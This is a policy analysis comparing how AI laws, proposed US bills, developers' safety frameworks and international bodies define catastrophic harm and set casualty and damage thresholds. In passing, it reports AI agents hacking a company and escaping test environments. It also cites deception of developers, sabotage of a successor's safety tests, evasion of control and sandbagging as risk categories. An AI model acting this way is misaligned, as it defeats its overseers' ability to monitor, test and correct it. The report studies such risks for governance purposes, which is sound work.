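One practical reason for such a rule is that popular products can cause many small harms. If a chatbot had 500 million users and its advice seriously injured one in 5 million each year, it would cause 100 injuries a year. A law that added these up and had no list of pathways would class a common kind of product defect as a catastrophe. However, the rule leaves out gradual harm, which Uuk and colleagues considered typical of systemic risks.

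### How New York reached the same number

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025 with a higher threshold. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) describes that version's "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is harder to show than a foreseeable and material risk.

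SB 53's threshold also started higher, at more than 100 people in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's later analysis gives it as more than 50.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, covers "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars" and includes the single-incident rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California now define catastrophic risk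 the same way.

New York's final law therefore covers a risk to 60 people, which the June 2025 version would not have covered. The law became weaker in other respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines. It still requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

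Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Trahan's office says her federal bill would bring it, along with the California and New York laws, under national rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, puts the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The bill adds a category of "imminent catastrophic risk", which Trahan's office defines in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed such a risk, according to WLRN's *With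 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The AI developer Anthropic drafted a rival bill, the AEGIS Act, and pitched it to lawmakers. News of the draft broke on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same two figures. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

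In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a draft with a different basis. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators debated a "duty of care", which would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Because a duty of care concerns how a developer behaves, officials could enforce it without first predicting 51 casualties.

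None of the three was close to becoming law by December. Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. By November, Cruz was hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

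Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting and audits. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

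AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

### A duty to report and a power to stop

The same threshold has very different effects in these texts:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Role of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
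| SB 53 (California) | In force | Determines which risks developers must assess, disclose and manage |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Limits when the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict development |
| AEGIS Act | Draft that Anthropic pitched in October | Limits when a judge may suspend a model at Commerce's request |

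California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the state can't use SB 53 to order a model off the market. If a model contributed to 60 deaths and its developer had followed its framework and reported the incident honestly, the developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 for the deaths, though it could still face claims under other laws.

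The figure of 50 matters less for incident reports. A developer must report even a single death or bodily injury if it results from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A developer may also have to report that a model deceived it, even if no one has been hurt, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

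The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require reports in more cases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, explains that unauthorised access to weights, deception and loss of control would each have to be reported even if no harm resulted. An agent that broke out of its test environment would probably have to be reported too. But the government could suspend development only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

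This difference affects how much harm a high threshold does. If lawmakers set it too high in a disclosure law, the public learns less about moderate risks. Too high a threshold for suspension may leave officials aware of a dangerous model but unable to stop it, while one set too low could let them halt a product used by millions of people because of a risk comparable to that of a bus crash.

### The dispute over 50 casualties

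The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would itself be subject to the law and relays reporters' view that the company's figures are high thresholds. Recent events lend some support to this criticism. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and other agents escaped their test environments. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that none of the recent incidents caused mass casualties or destruction worth billions of dollars.

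Officials would not have to wait for 51 casualties, because the threshold applies to harm that a model threatens to cause. A small break-in could be evidence that a much larger attack was coming. Imminence may be the harder condition to meet. Suppose evaluators found that a model had a 2% chance each year of helping someone kill 5,000 people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, but with no particular attack approaching, a judge might not call the risk imminent, and lowering the threshold from 50 people to 10 would not change that.

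Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, raises this problem and wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards for developers, which would apply whether or not a disaster was near.

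The main defence of Anthropic's number is that it comes from California. Business Today reports that the draft mirrors the language of SB 53, and an Anthropic spokesperson called its policies "sensible". But as CNA describes it, the draft has a shorter list of pathways than SB 53. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, but omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model. The draft also uses California's figures for a different purpose, since SB 53 gives nobody the power to suspend a model.

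A second defence is that the government would have tools other than suspension. The draft would still require developers to test their models, publish findings, submit to outside evaluation and report incidents to the Commerce Department, and ordinary criminal law would presumably still apply to anyone who used a model in an attack. However, the draft would bar every other government department, agency and officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

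US export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A company that has faced such intervention has a commercial interest in requiring a judge's approval for it, but the public also has an interest in preventing officials from shutting down a product for political reasons. The draft might not prevent a repeat, because an export restriction might not count as a suspension of deployment.

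Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Both use the same threshold, so he more likely called the proposal weaker because the Commerce Department would need to persuade a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law, which its critics dispute.

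### Why a local disaster can be "catastrophic"

An explosion in one building could injure 51 people, California's minimum. On the MIT grid, 51 deaths would be "substantial", two levels below catastrophic, and $1 billion of damage would be "severe", one level below. Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a disaster too small to be a global catastrophe had 10,000 deaths, nearly 200 times California's minimum. The explosion would fall far short of the 2022 federal Act's test of harm to civilisation worldwide.

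SB 53 also gives people more weight relative to money than these scales do. Its two figures work out to $20 million of damage per casualty, compared with $1 million per death in the 2008 markers and $100,000 at the top level of the MIT grid.

The low threshold makes more sense for identifying dangerous models than for measuring how bad a disaster is. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon might contribute to 60 deaths or 60 million, depending on the pathogen, the attacker and luck. A developer can't know the toll in advance, so a law that covered only risks to millions would invite arguments about whether a particular weapon could kill that many. Under SB 53, the developer has to consider the model once a toll above 50 is foreseeable. The list of pathways helps exclude disasters of the same size that have little to do with advanced AI, such as a train crash.

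State legislators are also responsible for the safety of people in one state. An attack that killed 500 Californians would be grave for them even if civilisation elsewhere was untouched, and their law does not require harm to cross a border. The drawback is that "catastrophic risk" in an American company's safety report need not mean a danger to humanity, or even to a whole city.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure in that definition could also stay unchanged for longer than the other definitions.

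### Damage to nature that nobody owns

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention environmental damage. Such damage can count if it injures enough people or if the damaged thing is property, which the law defines only as "tangible or intangible property". Property usually means something that a person, company or government owns.

Suppose a model helped someone create a biological weapon that destroyed $3 billion of commercial timber. The loss would exceed the $1 billion threshold, so the risk of such an attack could count as catastrophic. A state or national forest also has an owner, although its cash value might be a poor measure of the loss. If the weapon instead killed most of the plankton in part of the high seas, which no country owns, there would be no obvious property loss, however much ocean life died.

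Many cases lie between these two. American states often claim to hold wild animals in trust for the public, and a court might or might not treat that as ownership. Fishing companies could lose years of income if a wild stock collapsed, but they do not normally own fish that nobody has caught. The earlier version of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have given these companies a better argument, for example if they held fishing permits.

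Even damage to owned land counts only if it arises from a single incident and through one of the three pathways. A data centre that slowly drained an aquifer would meet neither condition. The EU AI Act's rule for serious incidents is simpler. It lists harm to the environment alongside harm to property, so officials do not have to identify an owner.

SB 53 also excludes falls in share value, however large, because they do not count as damage to property. According to Lau and colleagues, the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation in November 2026. If an AI cyberattack caused a fall of the same size, none of it would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

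## Severe harm in AI developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework, a voluntary policy that describes the worst harms the company's AI models might cause and the dangerous abilities it tests for. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of casualties, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no number. None of the three adopts California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or has a category for environmental harm.

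### OpenAI added a number and Anthropic dropped one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), set the same economic threshold but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. That reason supports a high threshold but doesn't explain why it should be thousands of casualties rather than hundreds or millions.

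Anthropic, by contrast, has stopped using figures to describe a catastrophe. Its September 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, as quoted in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, and its two examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

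Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. It therefore uses California's figures in its draft federal bill but not in its own policy. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines systemic risk in words close to California's, as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

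| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 (September 2025) |
| Worst class of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and other harms of the greatest severity | Severe harm, with no number |
| What the company tracks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
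| Environmental category | None | None | None |

If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold works out to $100 million of damage per casualty, five times the ratio in SB 53. On the MIT grid, 2,000 deaths would be "severe" but a $200 billion loss would be "catastrophic".

A poisoning that killed 3,000 people in one city would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would probably not destabilise global systems, as Anthropic's wording suggests a catastrophe would. A permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people and left the economy intact would fit Anthropic's wording but not OpenAI's definition.

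OpenAI's definition may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026.

### Why the environment is missing

Under its safety framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The framework does not list the environment, and applying the criteria to carbon emissions from data centres suggests why.

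| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Would data-centre emissions meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Frontier AI enables an identifiable path to severe harm | Possibly, through climate change |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities closely track the potential harm | No, because electricity use is not a capability |
| Severe | The harm could reach the threshold for casualties or money | Only in combination with other emissions |
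| Net new | The harm was not possible with the tools of 2021 | No, other industries already cause it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Partly, since the harm is slow but some of it is permanent |

Environmental damage from an attack fits OpenAI's framework better. If a model helped someone create a new organism that destroyed forests, the harm could be new and irreversible. But OpenAI would still measure its severity in casualties and money, so the loss of the forests would not count in itself.

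Anthropic's general reason for keeping its policy narrow is that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its definition is broad enough to include a worldwide ecological collapse, which would surely destabilise global systems. But its four capability thresholds are a poor way to detect a model that contributed to such a collapse by making oil cheaper to extract.

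Severity alone is not enough to put a harm on OpenAI's main list either. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a second group, "research categories", which do not yet meet the five criteria, even though a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 the company moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to monitor how people used the models after release. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to assess the risk of manipulation.

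### From a future disaster to a present capability

A company sets its thresholds by working backwards from a disaster, because it can't count the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. Assessors ask who might cause the disaster, what currently stops them and which ability in an AI model would remove that obstacle. They make that ability the threshold and design tests to check whether a model has it.

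OpenAI's cyber category covers the risk that one person or small group could hack military or industrial systems. Few people have the skill to do this, so OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes a model that could supply it, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

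The casualty figure helps OpenAI decide which categories to track, but the company's tests measure what a model can do, so it did not have to show that Astra would kill thousands of people. A model with a dangerous capability may never harm anyone, especially if it has good safeguards, and a model below every threshold could still contribute to a disaster that OpenAI had not foreseen.

A capability threshold also determines what the company must do. A model that reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

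Anthropic's safety commitments have become less strict. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

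### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in the safety reports (system cards) it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

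CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to developing them is that few people have the right expertise, perhaps a few hundred worldwide. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of those specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic describes the harm more specifically for CB-2 than in its general definition. A footnote refers to weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to, or worse than, those of COVID-19. Reported and excess deaths from the pandemic were each thousands of times higher than the low end of OpenAI's range. Anthropic does not specify which count it means, or how to weigh deaths against economic and social disruption.

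The policy suggests comparing the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were last year's model instead, each small improvement could look harmless even as the total grew. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, comparing help with known weapons against the tools available in 2021, whereas the EU AI Act's standard moves with the strongest models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic offers Fable for general use and limits direct access to Mythos to vetted users. The risk from each depends on who can use it and what its safeguards block.

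Anthropic released the next version on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

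thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have triggered the threshold. This is a fair criticism. Without a pass mark set in advance, outsiders can see that the model saves more time than its predecessor, but they can't tell how close it is to replacing a rare expert.

### A threshold met by forecast

Automated research is less directly tied to any particular harm. Anthropic worries that if AI speeds up AI research, every other danger on its list could arrive sooner. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress can also meet it, if automation is plausibly one of the causes.

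Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one would give an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows both conclusions because it covers acceleration that the company observes or expects.

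Allowing forecasts makes sense because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may act too late, but outsiders can't easily check a decision based on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report from August and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Even with that access, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Zinner points out that the public has not seen enough of the forecasts to judge the November decision.

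OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires much faster progress than Anthropic's. AI must produce a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The baselines differ, but a company could meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling its rate of progress and still be far below OpenAI's fivefold increase.

### Kasirzadeh's measurement objections

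Kasirzadeh treats a safety framework as a way to measure something nobody can observe directly, much as courts estimate a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record. Such a measure must be valid (it reflects what it is supposed to measure) and reliable (different assessors reach consistent results). She examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and raised six problems, which she argued are also relevant to the other companies' frameworks.

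One objection is that the numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification. Anthropic has since removed the numbers, which does not answer the objection and gives readers even less basis for deciding whether a given disaster would count. The comparison with COVID-19 gives some idea of the scale of harm CB-2 covers, but CB-1 has no equivalent. OpenAI has made its casualty figure more precise and argued for a high threshold in general, but it has not justified the figure itself.

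The 2023 definition was also limited to devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Later texts handle indirect causes better. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers sabotage, even if inadvertent, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. An AI system that quietly corrupted its successor's safety tests could qualify even if it injured nobody itself. OpenAI requires only that frontier AI "enabled" the path to severe harm. Neither text deals well with long chains of social causes, such as automation that weakens a government until it can no longer contain an epidemic.

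Kasirzadeh also warns that several models could together cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. An attacker might combine models that each passed their safety tests, or automation might slowly make many parts of society fragile at once. She suggests simulating how models interact, but cautions that the results might not carry over to the real world.

Anthropic's risk reports now cover all its deployed models together, and Anthropic accepts in its policy that the total risk depends on many developers. But no company can test every combination of its models with those of its rivals. If ten developers each kept their risk of causing a catastrophe to 1% a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 9.6% a year.

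Her other three objections concern vague safety levels, the limits of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and the lack of accountability when a company wrongly rates a model as safe. OpenAI now studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic has largely replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments that a model is safe, but it concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, so the reliability problem remains in another form. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers, but its policy cannot bind its rivals.

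## Disaster terms at the United Nations, the OECD and in national risk registers

Disaster agencies often classify an event by whether the people affected can cope, rather than by a fixed number of deaths. The United Nations (UN) defines a disaster as a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or society, at any scale, that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. Its explanatory note adds that the effects may test or exceed the community's ability to cope with its own resources. Both a flood that cuts off one valley and a pandemic that reaches every country can therefore be disasters.

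### From an AI hazard to an AI disaster

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has applied this approach to AI. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes terms based on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Experts and officials deliberated over the terms for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The examples in the table are illustrations.

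| Term | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An AI system could plausibly cause an incident | An engineer finds a fault in a hospital's dosing software before any patient receives a wrong dose |
| AI incident | AI harms health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment | A wrong dose makes a patient ill for a day |
| Serious AI incident | A death, or serious harm of the same kinds; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible | A wrong dose kills a patient |
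| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | The software fails and closes the only hospital on an island during an epidemic |

The definition of an AI disaster has no threshold for deaths or money, and the effects can be either "immediate and localised" or widespread and long-lasting. The island hospital and a worldwide collapse of health care would therefore both be AI disasters. Perset and Aranda list geographic scale, from a single entity to the whole world, among the dimensions that a reporting system could record, but none of their terms depends on it.

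The word "may" makes the capacity test loose. Read literally, the definition requires an event to disrupt a community but not to overwhelm it. The US definition of a catastrophic incident has a similar weakness.

Serious environmental damage counts as a serious incident even when nobody is hurt. To be a disaster, it must also disrupt a community or society. If an AI-controlled ship spilled chemicals that killed a remote coral reef, the loss would probably be a serious incident but not a disaster, unless people depended on the reef for food or income.

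The OECD terms are broader than California's law in that they cover "a series of events". Perset and Aranda explain that this wording allows for small incidents that add up to a serious one. Sixty AI-assisted bank thefts could therefore count together, whereas they might count separately under California's single-incident rule. But Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, so two countries could classify the same thefts differently.

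In March 2025 the OECD followed this work with Perset, Aranda and Rispal's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, selected from 88 candidates, and seven of them are mandatory. It keeps the substance of the 2024 definitions of an incident and a hazard. It is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, and it gives no instructions on how to respond to an incident.

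### Harms without a clear beginning or end

Some harms from AI continue at a low level for years, which makes them hard to report as incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call these "standing conditions" and give the example of psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. They distinguish standing conditions from what the OECD calls "hazards" because the harm is already happening.

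Gomez and colleagues designed a test with eight criteria to decide what an incident requires from other countries. The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for information sharing or support for a country's capacity, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The test separates the need for help from the need for coordination, which a capacity test can confuse. A country may need help with damage that stays within its borders, and a fast-spreading computer worm may require coordination even if every affected country can repair its own systems.

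They applied the criteria to ten incidents and escalated five, including a campaign of AI-assisted cyber-espionage. Two others led to alerts, and they discarded the remaining three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

Two of the escalated cases involved harms that built up across many people. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. The other involved psychological harm among ChatGPT users. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania.

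The results for these two cases are hard to reconcile. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping the individual harms raised their severity enough for escalation, which requires level 4 on a five-level scale. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine them. The MIT severity grid has the same limitation because it takes the highest level reached by any one kind of harm.

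Continuous worldwide harm creates another difficulty because it always crosses borders. Under a rule based on international spread, it would either count as a permanent emergency or be ignored. Gomez and colleagues suggest adopting the method banks use for fraud, which compares losses with a normal level and raises an alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. For example, a rise in the share of ChatGPT users at risk from 0.07% to 0.10%, or roughly 210,000 more people, could trigger a response. However, a rule that detected only changes would not reveal whether the normal level was already unacceptable.

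### Complex global shocks

The UN's closest term for a worldwide disaster is "complex global shock". Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring governments, UN agencies and others together when such a shock occurred. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states kept the term but did not create the platform. They asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing powers.

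The Pact describes these shocks as events that affect several sectors and severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. It gives no percentage for either. A disaster that killed 100 million people in one large country might not qualify unless its effects on trade, food or migration reached many others. A worldwide failure of payment systems could qualify even if few people died. The definition covers more than disease, unlike WHO's definition of a pandemic emergency, but it has less legal weight because the Pact is not a treaty.

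Astronomers have a more exact trigger for international action. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes a warning network that begins sharing information with governments when an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in late December 2024, passed that level in January 2025, and further observations had ruled out the danger by April. The trigger works because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and update the probability of impact. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI disaster in the same way, so a similar rule for AI would need to use something measurable, such as a model's capabilities.

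### Which hazards could escalate

In 2021 Guterres called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, responded with *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing on hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. The briefing applies the Johns Hopkins definition of a global catastrophic biological risk, a disaster beyond the world's collective control, to hazards of every kind.

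The paper drops the words "sudden" and "extraordinary" from the original definition, so its version can include a slow collapse of food supplies as well as an engineered pandemic. It adds that such an event could kill at least 10% of the world's population or change humanity's future course, and acknowledges that the 10% figure is arbitrary.

To choose the hazards, Stauffer and colleagues began with a UN list of 302, from flash floods to nuclear weapons. They asked specialists which ones could escalate into a global catastrophe and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the percentage of respondents who thought it could escalate, and excluded hazards with fewer than five responses. The ten with the highest agreement were:

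- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- **Technological:** nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices
- **Social:** international armed conflict and environmental damage from conflict

This method measures how far respondents agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it might kill. All 26 respondents who rated armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. More people (38) thought flash floods could escalate, but they scored only 49% because 39 disagreed. The number of respondents doesn't affect the score, so a hazard rated by five people who all thought it could escalate would rank above one that 95 out of 100 thought could escalate.

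Small differences in who answered could therefore change the top ten. Asteroids are not in it, although the UN list includes objects from space and the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act names asteroid impacts. None of the 24 hazards that the UN classes as environmental are in it either, and Stauffer and colleagues found much disagreement about that group. Environmental damage still appears under other headings. For example, algal blooms can result from excess nutrients in the water, which two planetary boundaries are meant to limit.

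The original 302 hazards did not include climate change or AI. After respondents pointed this out, Stauffer and colleagues added both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. They describe AI as a possible contributor to war, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and also as an existential risk in its own right. RAND's assessment for the US government likewise treated AI partly as something that increases other risks.

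### Gaps in governance

Stauffer and colleagues argue that governments have designed their systems for events of known frequency and manageable severity. They identify ten features that hazards with escalation potential tend to share, and match each with a weakness in governance. Five of the pairs are:

| Feature of the hazard | Weakness in governance | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Too little preparation | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
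| Worldwide reach | Governments act mainly within their own borders | COVID-19 |
| Harm beyond the usual capacity to respond | Emergency services become overwhelmed | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Technological origin | Rules lag behind research | Work on more transmissible bird flu, 2011 |
| No close precedent | Planners concentrate on familiar threats | Chernobyl, 1986 |

They recommend that central government take responsibility for the worst risks instead of adding them to the work of disaster agencies. They also want planners to look for "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from growing. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, one might be disconnecting part of a power grid before the failure spreads.

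Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their examples all come from disasters that stayed below the level of a global catastrophe. The examples are good evidence that institutions struggle with smaller emergencies, but they cannot show which reforms would work in a much larger one. The briefing does not name an institution that should take charge, and states that none has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale.

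### "Catastrophic" in the UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's National Risk Register uses "catastrophic" for national emergencies. The 2023 edition rates a reasonable worst case for each risk on five levels of impact. The highest level, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths or an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds, each rated on its own scale.

The threshold of 1,000 deaths is 20 times California's figure of 50 casualties, but far below the MIT grid's threshold for a catastrophe, 1 million deaths, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths. A loss of £10 billion, or about $13 billion, would fall into the gap that Saeri and colleagues left between severe and catastrophic losses.

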